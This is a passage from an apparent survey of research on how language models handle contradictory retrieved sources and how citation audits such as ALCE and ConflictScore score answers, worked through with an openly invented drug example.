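An earlier benchmark, *WikiContradict* (2024), found that none of five models reliably reported when two passages disagreed. It consists of 253 cases in which two Wikipedia passages give different answers to a question. Since both passages come from the same encyclopedia, a model has no obvious reason to prefer one. Human evaluators made more than 3,500 judgments of the models' answers. The models did worst when noticing the contradiction took some reasoning.

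*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger set of questions and longer web documents. Its benchmark, ConfRAG, has 1,814 real questions with an average of 9.58 retrieved paragraphs each, and the paragraphs explicitly contradict each other for 57.2% of the questions. In CONFLICTS, the sources were incompatible for 40% of questions, not counting complementary information as a conflict. The two benchmarks selected their questions differently, so neither figure estimates how often a typical search returns contradictions. Both benchmarks show that researchers can find contradictory pages on the real web without inventing them.

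ConfRAG scores a model on how well it groups the answers in the paragraphs, covers all of them, and covers the reasons behind them. Yuan and colleagues found large shortfalls even in GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models in early 2025. A model that covers every answer and keeps each with its own reasons has avoided both silent choice and most blending. However, a low score does not show whether the model chose silently or blended.

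Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 5,781 cases. In cases with one correct answer, the best accuracy was 68% when facts had changed over time, 62% when some of the evidence was misinformation, and 44% when the conflict came from a faulty reasoning step. The other cases called for a balanced summary, and the researchers estimated how much each piece of evidence had contributed to the summary.

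To make the estimate, a separate small model calculates how probable the summary is with different combinations of the evidence in its prompt. A document counts as contributing a lot if the summary becomes much less probable without it. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of documents about different subjects with the same name, the first document contributed 69% on average, although each case had about three documents. As in CONFLICTS, good support did not guarantee balance. On questions with opposing perspectives, the evidence supported 92.5% of the claims made by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, but its summaries drew on that evidence unevenly.

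This score doesn't detect blending either. A summary could pair the benefit from one trial with the number of patients from another and still get a perfect score for balance, as long as it drew on both trials equally.

Models may leave out a conflict because they fail to pair the two sentences that conflict. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, gave 14 open models pairs of texts about the same subject, such as two news reports or two reviews of a scientific paper. The models had to extract every point on which the texts agreed, every point on which they conflicted, and every point found in only one text. The best model's F1 score was more than 75% for points in only one text, but 61% for agreements and 49% for conflicts. When given the relevant pair of sentences, even small models were much better at recognising a conflict. Other models produced most of the benchmark's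 labels, although people who checked a sample agreed with at least 83% of them.

If the difficulty is finding the conflicting pair, prompting a model to look for conflicts before writing should help, as it did in CONFLICTS. A model writing a long answer from ten passages has many more pairs to compare than one working from two news reports.

### Letting the documents debate

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) created RAMDocs, a benchmark in which several kinds of conflict occur at once. It has 500 questions from AmbigDocs, each with one to three valid answers because of a shared name. One to three documents support each valid answer. For each question, the researchers then added up to two documents with the correct answer replaced by a false one, and up to two that were irrelevant or of poor quality. Questions have an average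 of 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer.

A model therefore has to report some differences and suppress others. For the question "What year was Michael Jordan born?", 1963 is right for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor of the same name, but 1998 comes from a falsified document. A model that always picks one answer would leave out a correct year, and one that reports every answer would include 1998. The best existing method, using Llama 3.3 70B, had an exact-match score of only 32.6%.

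Wang and colleagues' own method, MADAM-RAG, works in rounds:

1. The system gives each document to a separate agent, which is a copy of the same language model. The agent answers the question from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, reads all the answers and writes a combined answer with an explanation.
3. Each agent receives the combined answer and the explanation, rereads its own document, and keeps or changes its answer.
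4. The aggregator combines the answers again. The process stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if it meets a stopping rule.

In the Jordan example, the agents with the two correct documents keep their answers because the documents are about different people. The agent that answered 1998 cannot defend its answer because its document is about the same basketball player as the document that gives 1963.

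With Llama 3.3 70B, the method beat a strong alternative by 11.4 points on AmbigDocs and gained up to 15.8 points on FaithEval, which tests resistance to false information. On FaithEval, the aggregator accounted for 19 points of accuracy and the repeated rounds for 5.3, so most of the benefit came from reading the documents separately and comparing the answers.

Separate reading should also reduce blending at the first step, because an agent with one document has no second document to mix in. But the aggregator can still merge the agents' answers, and the reported scores do not separate merged answers from other mistakes. The debate can show that 1963 and 1998 cannot both be right for the same man, but the agents need some other reason to prefer 1963. Wang and colleagues found that a substantial gap remained, especially when false documents became more common or some valid answers had far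 fewer documents than others.

### Which source wins

Several experiments have forced models to choose between two conflicting sources, to test which features of a source affect the choice. The models could not write a free answer, so these experiments cannot show whether models would blend the sources. The results do suggest which source a model would follow if it chose one without mentioning the conflict.

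Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote short scenarios in which two observers report different facts, and stated how often each observer had been right before. They then swapped only the two accuracy records. A model that always followed the observer with the better record would change its choices by 100 percentage points, and one that ignored the records would change them by 0. In similar tests, the researchers changed when the events happened, whether the reports rested on independent evidence, and the order of the text. A minus sign means a change in the opposite direction from the other models.

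| Model | Records of accuracy | Time of events | Independence of evidence | Order of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88 | 87 | 27 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73 | 58 | 18 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 | 25 | 55 | −2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 68 | 70 | −14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 44 | 0 | −8 |

When asked directly, all six models identified the observer with the better record at least 98% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B did so in 99.5% of cases but ignored the records when choosing. As with doctors' hedges, recognising a relevant fact did not ensure that the model used it. GPT-6 Sol's low figure for independence may be less of a weakness than it looks, because the independence test also varied the accuracy records, and a model that always follows the better record can respond only a little to anything else.

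In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a series of risk measurements and a written summary that pointed to opposite predictions. The models usually followed the more recent source. They were less consistent when one source was plainly unreliable, either because half its numbers were missing or because a note described its observations as incomplete or corrupted. They did worst when a forecasting tool contradicted correct measurements, and some followed the tool nearly every time if the measurements came first in the prompt. All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the data were artificial.

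Models also favour some types of source over others. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people and things, attributed to fictional sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. When "Can't be answered" was an option, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability of about 12% or less, although nothing in the prompt could settle the conflict.

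The effect of order is less predictable. Carletti and colleagues found that later evidence had more influence, while Yang and colleagues found that earlier evidence did. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changing the order shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 points in one direction and InternVL3.5-14B's by 39 points in the other. A developer therefore cannot correct for order by always putting the best source first or last, and would have to test the particular model and task.

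### Counting the same evidence twice

Repetition can outweigh the quality of a source. When Schuster and colleagues showed models a social media user's version of a fact twice and a government agency's version once, all 13 models switched to the social media version, even though the repeated text came from the same user and added no evidence. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore their original preference. In one small model, fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by up to 79%.

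Repeating a report can make a model more likely to accept its claims, and rewording the copies can strengthen the effect. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes a test in which models labelled false statements about invented people as true, false or unsure. Gemini Pro accepted 11% of the statements after one news report, 59% after three identical copies, and all of them after three reports with different wording. The small model phi4 went from 33% to 96% after identical copies alone. News sites often rewrite the same agency story, so a search can easily return three wordings of one report. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attributing evidence to a source changes how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing confirms the attribution.

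Models can also count the same evidence twice in medical research, because one trial can produce several papers. STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, led to a main report and a later analysis of the same patients. ARISE was a separate trial. Krishna and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 which of the two later papers came from an independent study, and it correctly chose ARISE in all ten runs. But when it weighed the evidence for erenumab in a separate task, it counted the second STRIVE paper as independent confirmation in all five runs. The same happened with a drug for asthma and one for kidney disease.

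In an answer with citations, this mistake could appear as "two trials found that erenumab reduces migraines", with links to the two STRIVE papers. Each paper supports the benefit, but neither supports the count of two trials, which comes from blending the papers.

In two further cases, GPT-5.5 counted the same trial twice in four of five runs. It never did so once each paper was labelled with its trial and the model was told to combine evidence by trial, and it still counted independent trials separately. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, did not improve. The experiment covered only 14 hand-picked medical topics, and repeating a prompt five times shows how stable a model's response is, not how common the mistake is.

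Counting every source exactly once can be wrong as well, because reports with a common origin may still add something. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard result for measurements with normally distributed errors. If the errors of *k* reports all have the same variance, and every pair has the correlation ρ, the reports are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

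independent ones. Three reports with unrelated errors (ρ = 0) are worth three, three perfect copies (ρ = 1) are worth one, and three reports with a correlation of 0.5 are worth one and a half.

Shao and colleagues tested models on a similar problem, using yes-or-no reports so that the researchers could calculate the correct probability exactly. Two sources gave three reports each, and every report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers told the models to count only the first report from each source. When reports from the same source had unrelated errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their estimates moved further from the correct probability because they discarded good evidence. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates worse when the errors were unrelated and better when the reports were copies.

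Later papers on a trial fall between these extremes. A follow-up of START, a trial of early treatment for HIV, reported longer-term benefits that the original paper could not have included. An answer should use those results but still count START as one trial.

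## How a citation audit works, step by step

A citation audit compares each part of an answer with the text it cites. The auditor splits the answer into claims, links each claim to its citations, fetches the cited text, judges whether that text supports the claim, and combines the verdicts into a score. A mistake at any step can cause the audit to pass an unsupported claim or fail a supported one.

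The judging step comes from Rashkin and colleagues, whose "According to P, s" test is part of a framework they call "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). The framework also requires the system to supply the passages along with the statement. Human judges first decided whether they could understand the statement, and only then compared it with the source.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human reader with a model. Its benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), has 3,000 questions. A language model answers each one from 100-word passages, with up to three citations per statement, and a second model checks the citations. Many later audits use or adapt ALCE's two scores, citation recall and citation precision.

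### Citation recall and citation precision

ALCE treats each sentence of an answer as one statement. Let *s* be a statement and *C* the passages it cites. The checker φ(text, *s*) returns 1 if the text supports the statement and 0 otherwise.

The **citation recall** of a statement is 1 if the statement has at least one citation and φ(all passages in *C* joined together, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise. The citation recall of an answer is the average over its statements. A statement without a citation scores 0 even if it needs no source, such as "I'm happy to help". Gao and colleagues accept this because almost all sentences that models write need a citation.

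**Citation precision** applies to each citation separately. A citation *c* is "irrelevant" if both of these conditions hold:

- The passage does not support the statement by itself: φ(*c*, *s*) = 0.
- The other citations support the statement without it: φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise it scores 0. An answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

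This rule allows more citations than the minimum needed to support a statement. If two passages each support it on their own, neither counts as irrelevant. Gao and colleagues allow such extra citations because human writers use them to add credibility, and readers may welcome them for medical advice. Two passages that support a statement only in combination also both count as relevant, because removing either would leave the statement without full support.

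ALCE's rule can unfairly penalise a passage that supports only part of a statement. Suppose two passages together support a sentence and a third confirms half of it. The rule counts the third as "irrelevant", although a reader might find it useful. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang used a different rule with human judges. It credits a partly supporting citation if the citations together support the whole statement and no single one does so alone. The third passage would get credit under this rule. In an example from *ALiiCE* (2024), one citation supports a whole sentence and another supports only one of its claims, so the second would still get no credit.

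Scores with the same name may not be comparable across papers. Saxena and colleagues, for instance, use "citation recall" to mean the share of a fixed list of correct citations that a system finds.

### Scoring the Orvelin answer by hand

The invented answer about Orvelin makes three claims in two sentences, with four citations. ALCE would score the sentences, but scoring the claims gives more detail.

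| Claim | Cited passages | Verdict | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orvelin is a treatment for colitis. | A | Not supported: A limits the drug to adults after an earlier treatment has failed. | 0 | A: 0 |
| Orvelin reduces relapses. | B | Not supported: according to B, it "may" do so. | 0 | B: 0 |
| Trials of more than 600 adults showed an effect over twelve months. | B, C | Not supported: the twelve-month trial found no effect. | 0 | B: 0, C: 0 |

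Recall is 0 of 3 and precision is 0 of 4. The corrected answer makes four claims, each supported by the one passage it cites, so its recall and precision are both 4 of 4.

These results assume that the auditor keeps every qualifier and demands full support. The next table shows how the bad answer's scores change if the auditor is less careful. The last two rows assume that every citation earns partial credit, including the one to C, which gives the number of patients and the duration correctly.

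| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Full claims, full support | 0 of 3 (0%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| The third claim shrinks to "a trial showed an effect" | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| The third claim becomes three fragments | 3 of 5 (60%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Partial support earns half a point | 1.5 of 3 (50%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Partial support counts as support | 3 of 3 (100%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

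In the second row, the splitter dropped "of more than 600 adults" and "over twelve months". Passage B is enough to support what remains, and Passage C doesn't support it, so the citation to C is irrelevant.

In the third row, the fragments are "the trials included more than 600 adults", "a trial lasted twelve months" and "a trial showed an effect". The first needs both passages, the second needs only C, and the third needs only B. All three are true of the trials, so an answer that had no supported claims before the split now has a recall of 60%. Splitting a blended claim finely tends to raise its score, because the sources support each fragment on its own.

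A splitting error can also make a good answer fail. If the splitter changed "may reduce relapses" in the corrected answer to "reduces relapses", both scores would fall from 4 of 4 to 3 of 4.

### Splitting an answer without losing its qualifiers

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of splitting a sentence into claims with an example that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. A claim that keeps only the country and the number loses the date and the area the figure covers. If the whole sentence stays as one claim, a wrong year counts against it as much as a wrong population.

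Their method separates the sentence into a core fact and two qualifiers and scores each, so an answer with only the year wrong gets two points out of three. This works well for a wrong date but scores a blend too high, because a blend takes its core fact and qualifiers from different sources. If a checker accepted the effect in the third Orvelin claim but rejected the number of patients and the duration, the claim would still earn a point. On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, the method's scores were slightly closer to human scores than those of a method that keeps claims whole. But the human scores also counted small separate facts, which favours a method that splits claims.

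*The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes a system that uses a different remedy. The system looks for evidence on each part of a claim, such as who, what and when, then scores that evidence against the full claim.

*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for auditing medical answers. The tool writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object. Its instructions put negations, hedges and conditions into the relation, as in "Drug A / may cause / side effect X" or "Drug A / reduces X when / taken with food". They do not mention patient groups, doses or durations, so a claim splitter could follow them and still drop "in adults" from a claim.

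Ji and colleagues trained smaller models to split answers into claims and inspected 50 of the resulting sets. In 12 sets, the model had divided one fact into overlapping claims. In 8 it had merged several facts, and in 3 it had included a claim that was not in the answer. Overlapping claims can change the score, although Ji and colleagues consider them harmless. If an answer has one supported claim and one unsupported claim, dividing the supported one in two raises the share of supported claims from 50% to 67%.

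*AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark from NashNova Research that tests AI agents on 230 real financial questions, has a stricter rule. Each claim must keep "all material qualifiers" from the answer, and a claim with a number must keep any unit, currency or period the answer gives. However, the splitter skips forecasts, opinions and recommendations, so an audit that used it would not check "Patients with colitis should take Orvelin". It would therefore miss one of the three changes that Peters and Chin-Yee looked for, in which a description turns into advice.

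### Linking the claims and fetching the text

The position of a citation does not always show which claims it covers. The second sentence of the Orvelin answer has separate citations for its two claims. If both B and C had come at the end of the sentence, the auditor would have had to guess whether C was also cited for "It reduces relapses".

Auditors also need a policy for claims without citations. *CiteEval* (2025) proposes two scores, one that penalises uncited statements that need a source and one that ignores all uncited statements. The second score covers only the claims readers can check, but a system could raise it by citing just its safest claims.

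Fetching the text is easy in ALCE, because the benchmark stores the passages the model read. But a product may give only a web address, and the page may have changed since the model read it. Sometimes the source never existed. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system to catch invented references to research papers. It extracts the details of each reference and looks them up in its memory and on the web before giving a verdict.

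If the text of a cited source is unavailable, the auditor cannot know whether it supports the claim. *InsightRAG* (2026), which tests AI-written surveys of research, counts such references as unsupported. This keeps the scoring simple, but it treats a failure to find the source as a fault in the claim.

The auditor also has to choose how much text to read. A single passage may leave out a restriction that appears elsewhere in the document, so InsightRAG's checker reads the whole cited paper. But small checkers can read only a limited amount of text, and they can miss evidence when the input is too long. In one case from *ALiiCE*, the joined passages were too long for ALCE's checker.

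Saving evidence while the system works avoids some of these problems. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) gives research agents credit for a correct answer only if a program can recover it from the evidence they saved. The program mostly matches text, and a match doesn't prove that the evidence supports the claim, so the researchers test support separately.

### Judging passages together or one at a time

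ALCE joins the cited passages before judging whether they support a claim, which is the right approach when the claim combines facts. Rashkin and colleagues give the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, which add up to 558 minutes. If each figure came from a different passage, a checker that read the passages one at a time would find that none of them supported the total.

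Joining the passages can also let a blended claim pass. This could have happened if the retriever had returned one sentence from the paper on each of the two original Orvelin trials.

> **Passage F, from the paper on the small trial:** The trial found fewer relapses on Orvelin than on placebo.
>
> **Passage G, from the paper on the large trial:** The trial followed 600 adults for twelve months.

The model writes:

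> A twelve-month trial of 600 adults found fewer relapses on Orvelin (F, G).

Neither passage supports this claim, but joined together they read like two sentences about the same trial, so the checker could easily accept the claim. The precision rule would not catch the error. Neither passage seems sufficient alone, so removing either one would break the apparent support, and both citations would count as necessary. The false claim would then score 100% on both measures.

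ALCE reduces this risk by putting each passage's title above its text. The titles show that F and G come from different papers, but the checker still has to notice that "the trial" refers to a different trial in each. An auditor could also ask the checker to name the passage that supports each part of the claim and to confirm that all the parts concern the same trial.

Other systems check each cited document separately instead of joining them. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) explains that the ARGUE framework requires every cited document to support the full sentence. This rule rejects the Orvelin blend, but it also rejects the total for the films.

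MedRAGChecker shows its checker all the retrieved passages, whether or not the answer cites them, and asks for one of three labels:

- **Entail:** any one of the passages clearly supports the claim.
- **Contradict:** any one of them clearly states the reverse.
- **Neutral:** the passages do not give enough information either way.

On a strict reading, both the Orvelin blend and the total for the films would be Neutral, because no single passage supports either. In the original answer, "Orvelin is a treatment for colitis" would also be Neutral. "Orvelin reduces relapses" would be Contradict, because the checker would see Passage C even though the answer cites only B for that claim.

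Ji and colleagues report the share of Entail labels as "faithfulness" and the share of Contradict labels as the "hallucination rate". Many overgeneralised claims go beyond the source without contradicting it, so they lower faithfulness but leave the hallucination rate unchanged. A reader who looks only at the hallucination rate will miss them.

*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) uses a rule that handles both kinds of claim. For each fact, annotators list the quotes that support it alone and the combinations that support it together. An answer gets credit for the fact if it cites one of those single quotes or every quote in a listed combination. The list would include the three running times but not F and G. The rule requires someone to list the facts and their evidence in advance, so it suits a benchmark better than an audit of new answers.

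### How much support is enough

Cited passages often support real answers only partially, so the way an audit counts partial support can change its result considerably. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) reports on a yearly evaluation of search systems. Assessors working from scratch judged 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage, and found full support in 41% and partial support in 25%. The track gives 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support and 0 for no support, which makes the average score 53%. The score would be 41% if only full support counted, and 65% if partial support counted as full.

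InsightRAG's checker labels each claim as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported. The published "Supported" rate combines fully and partially supported claims, and the partially supported ones include claims that overstate their source. All three claims in the bad Orvelin answer could therefore count as supported, including the one that blends two trials.

Some audits define even "full" support loosely. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) instructs a checker to read all the cited text together and label a statement "fully supported" if the text supports "most information" in it. The instructions reserve this label for statements that are almost identical to parts of the text. By that standard, "Orvelin may reduce relapses" could fully support "Orvelin reduces relapses", since the two sentences differ by little more than one word.

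### Choosing a checker

ALCE's checker, TRUE, is an entailment model, trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It has 11 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest language models, and takes little compute to run. Its output is only yes or no, so it cannot report partial support. It may also have learned a loose standard, because its training data included FEVER, where annotators needed only "strong reason to believe" a claim.

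A large general-purpose model can follow detailed instructions, distinguish several levels of support and quote the sentence it based its verdict on. For example, an auditor can tell it to reject a claim that drops the source's "may" or widens the source's patient group. But its results depend on those instructions, as the loose definition of "fully supported" shows.

Large models also cost more. Ji and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label claims and then trained three small medical models to imitate its labels. GPT-4.1 cost about $0.02 per claim, and the three small models together cost about $0.0004. At those prices, checking the 55,388 claims in Lopez-Martinez's experiment on drug labels would cost about $1,100 with GPT-4.1 and $22 with the small models.

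However, the small models can inherit the large model's mistakes, and large models do not always agree. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave the same label to 96% of claims in answers to questions based on research abstracts, but to only 32% of claims in answers to medical questions from Reddit.

People can judge scope and certainty in context, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other, so many audits use a model for most claims and people for a sample. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) combines three methods. A program measures how similar each claim is to its citation, GPT-5.4 rates support from 1 to 5, and two of the researchers rate 50 examples on the same scale. The similarity score is the least useful for finding overstated claims, since removing a "may" or an "only" hardly changes it.

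### Combining the verdicts

An average over claims can make errors look rare even when many answers contain one. *AgenticFinBench* tested 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Hallucinated claims made up 0.03% to 2.38% of all claims, but 0.9% to 47.0% of answers contained at least one. The rate per answer is higher because long answers contain many claims. If answers have 28 claims each, the average in Lopez-Martinez's experiment, and each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, 43% of answers will contain an error.

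Averages also give every claim the same weight, so a wrong publication date counts as much as a missing age limit, although only the missing age limit could harm a patient. *AgenticFinBench* instead deducts 3 points for a minor error, 12 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as an error that reverses the main conclusion.

### Keeping support and truth apart

The same benchmark also treats where a claim came from and whether it is true as separate questions. The auditor first checks each claim against the agent's trace, the record of everything the agent retrieved or calculated. A claim is "grounded" only if the trace supports all its important content and qualifiers. The agent's own reasoning does not count as evidence. The auditor then checks whether the claim is true, using outside sources if necessary.

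| Outcome | Does the trace support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | It may be true, false or unsettled. |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | Outside evidence confirms it. |
| Unverified | No | The evidence does not settle it. |
| Hallucinated | No | Outside evidence refutes it. |

For example, an agent wrote that shares in the toy company Pop Mart had risen 16.6% since the start of the year. The data it had retrieved implied a fall of about 17%, so the claim was hallucinated. If the data had wrongly shown that rise, the same claim would have been false but grounded.

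Depending on the system, 43% to 91% of the claims that a test of grounding alone would count as hallucinations were true. They were still a problem for readers who wanted to check them, because nothing the agent retrieved supported them. A grounded claim can also have the wrong citation, because a trace contains much more than the cited passages.

MedRAGChecker addresses both questions together by checking each claim against the retrieved passages and a knowledge graph, a database of links between drugs, diseases and side effects. In one example, its text checker gave a 93% probability that the passages supported the claim "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". The passages did not mention Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness associated with aspirin in such children. The claim's plausibility score from the graph was 5%, which lowered the combined score to 18%.

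The final verdict was right, and a warning of this kind could protect a patient. But the graph tests whether the claim fits established medical knowledge, not whether the passage supports it, so a faithful report of a mistaken paper could also fail.

The result also depends on how complete the graph is. The measured hallucination rate rose from 29% to 34% with a graph that covered 63% of the term pairs in the claims, and fell to 25% with one that covered 94%. Ji and colleagues therefore use the graph only when the text checker is confident that a claim has support and the graph strongly disagrees.

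They report that people agreed with the combined verdict in 69.8% of the cases where the graph changed the outcome, and with the text checker's verdict in 63.4%. These figures are hard to interpret because they should add up to 100%. In each such case, one verdict is that the passages support the claim and the other is that they do not.

### Facts the answer left out

Like Lopez-Martinez's check of drug answers, all these steps start from the claims in the answer, so they cannot detect a relevant fact that the answer omits. Suppose the model had written only this:

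> In a six-month trial of 40 adults with colitis, patients on Orvelin had fewer relapses than patients on placebo (B).

Passage B fully supports the claim, so citation recall and precision are both 100%. But the user never learns that a larger and longer trial found no effect, or that the drug is only for adults whose earlier treatment has failed. "Recall" can be misleading because in search it usually means the share of relevant material that a system finds, while citation recall is the share of the answer's statements that have support.

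Gao and colleagues demonstrated the problem by answering each question with the first two sentences of the top-ranked passage and citing that passage. On one of ALCE's three sets of questions, these answers scored 98.7% on both citation measures, while ChatGPT's answers had a citation recall of 73.6%. But the copied sentences contained only 18.9% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's answers. This shortcut is detectable in ALCE because the benchmark also scores correctness against a reference answer.

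*The Warrant Gap* uses the label "undercutter" for evidence that seems to support a claim until the reader learns of a missing condition or an omitted contrary finding. Its method provides a label for this problem but does not solve it.

As with drug labels, finding omissions requires a separate list of what a good answer should include. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that extracts key facts, called nuggets, from relevant documents. It measures how many nuggets each answer covers and separately checks whether the cited documents support each sentence.

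For Orvelin, a short list might contain the restriction to certain adults, the lack of data on severe kidney disease, the benefit in the small trial and the lack of effect in the large one. The one-sentence answer covers one of these four facts. But the list can include only what its makers have found. If they had also missed the twelve-month trial, the list would have three facts, and the audit would not show that the best evidence was missing.

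## Claims that one source supports and another contradicts

Many audits pass a claim if at least one source supports it, even if others contradict it. This rule works well when the sources agree. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) scored an answer by the share of its claims that a chosen body of text supports, assuming that this text does not contradict itself. They warned that the score is unsuitable where sources often conflict, and they checked biographies against Wikipedia, which they considered reasonably consistent. Even so, one of the 30 unsupported claims they examined from the search assistant Perplexity concerned a film producer's awards, which Wikipedia reported differently in two places.

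Later work applies the same rule. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), people checking claims under the FActScore definition accepted a claim if any Wikipedia page verified it. *DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI research tools, counts a statement as unsupported only if none of the listed sources supports it.

### A perfect score that hides a contradiction

Suppose a user asks how to take Orvelin, and the search returns two invented passages.

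> **Drug label:** Take Orvelin on an empty stomach.
>
> **Pharmacy website:** Take Orvelin with food.

The model writes "Take Orvelin with food" and cites the pharmacy's page, but the drug's label contradicts this. Citation recall and citation precision are both 100% because the cited page fully supports the claim. An audit that included the label would still pass the claim if it required only one supporting passage. The patient gets a confident instruction with no sign of the contradiction.

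Some fact-checking schemes have a separate verdict for conflicting sources. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a collection of real-world claims, includes the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". *ElementCheck* (2026) instead tells the checker to answer "not enough evidence" when different sources support and contradict the same part of a claim. This stops the claim from passing, but groups it with claims that no source mentions. Even when a separate verdict is available, *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that language models acting as judges use it too rarely.

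### How ConflictScore works

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure how much of an answer rests on disputed evidence. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. A language model compares every claim with every document separately, and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
3. A program combines the labels into two scores.

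A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Suppose an answer has *n* claims, and that *s* documents support a given claim while *c* documents contradict it. The two scores are:

**ConflictScore-Count** = (number of claims with *s* > 0 and *c* > 0) / *n*

**ConflictScore-Ratio** = the average of *c* / (*s* + *c*) over all *n* claims

Lower is better for both the count score and the ratio. One document supports "Take Orvelin with food" and one contradicts it, so its count score is 1 and its ratio is 0.5.

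In the paper's main example, an answer makes six claims, each supported by at least one document, so FActScore would give it a perfect 1.0. But other documents contradict four of the claims, so the count score is 4/6, or 0.67. The ratio score is 0.38. Since the two undisputed claims each contribute 0 to the ratio score, the four disputed ones must average about 0.57. This means that, on average, more than half of the relevant documents contradicted each disputed claim.

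Comparing every claim with every document takes a lot of computation. Checking an answer with 28 claims against ten retrieved passages takes 280 comparisons. Showing the model all the documents at once is faster, but Liu and colleagues warn that it often reduces accuracy, because models merge or overlook contradictory details in long inputs.

### Detecting conflicts

To test the method, Liu and colleagues built ConflictBench from five existing sets of questions. Each of its 2,293 items has a claim and several documents, and the task is to decide whether one document supports the claim and another contradicts it. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 93% of the items. It missed about 127 of the 1,280 conflicts and reported a conflict in about 23 of the 1,013 items that had none. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were about equally accurate.

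Most of the items without a conflict were easy. In 934 of them, the claim came with a supporting document and random documents about other questions, so the model only had to classify the random ones as irrelevant. The other 79 came from ConflictingQA, which uses real web pages on contentious questions such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. On these, Gemini wrongly reported a conflict 16% of the time, and Claude Haiku 29%. An audit of real search results could therefore have many more false alarms than the overall accuracy suggests.

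The researchers also examined 50 of Gemini's errors by hand:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| The reference label was wrong or out of date | 28 |
| The document contradicted itself | 11 |
| The model drew the wrong conclusion from the text | 6 |
| The model or label confused different people or things | 5 |

If faulty labels caused 28 of every 50 errors, Gemini's true accuracy would be about 97%. But the researchers looked only at cases where Gemini disagreed with the label, and faulty labels could also have made some of its wrong answers look right.

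The method allows only one label per document, so it cannot properly label documents that contradict themselves. One article reported research suggesting that cats may be able to read human emotions, then concluded that there was no scientific evidence for this. The reference label was "supports" and Gemini's was "contradicts". Both labels are defensible.

ConflictBench also only tests whether a conflict exists. A model can correctly detect a conflict while mislabelling several documents, as long as it finds one on each side. The ratio score needs every label to be correct, so the 93% does not apply to it.

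### Asking for balanced answers

Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports on 100 contentious topics, using web pages that disagreed. One prompt asked only for a report. A "balanced" prompt also told the models to hedge and acknowledge different views, and a third gave detailed rules for doing so. The table shows the average share of claims in conflict.

| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Detailed rules |
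|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

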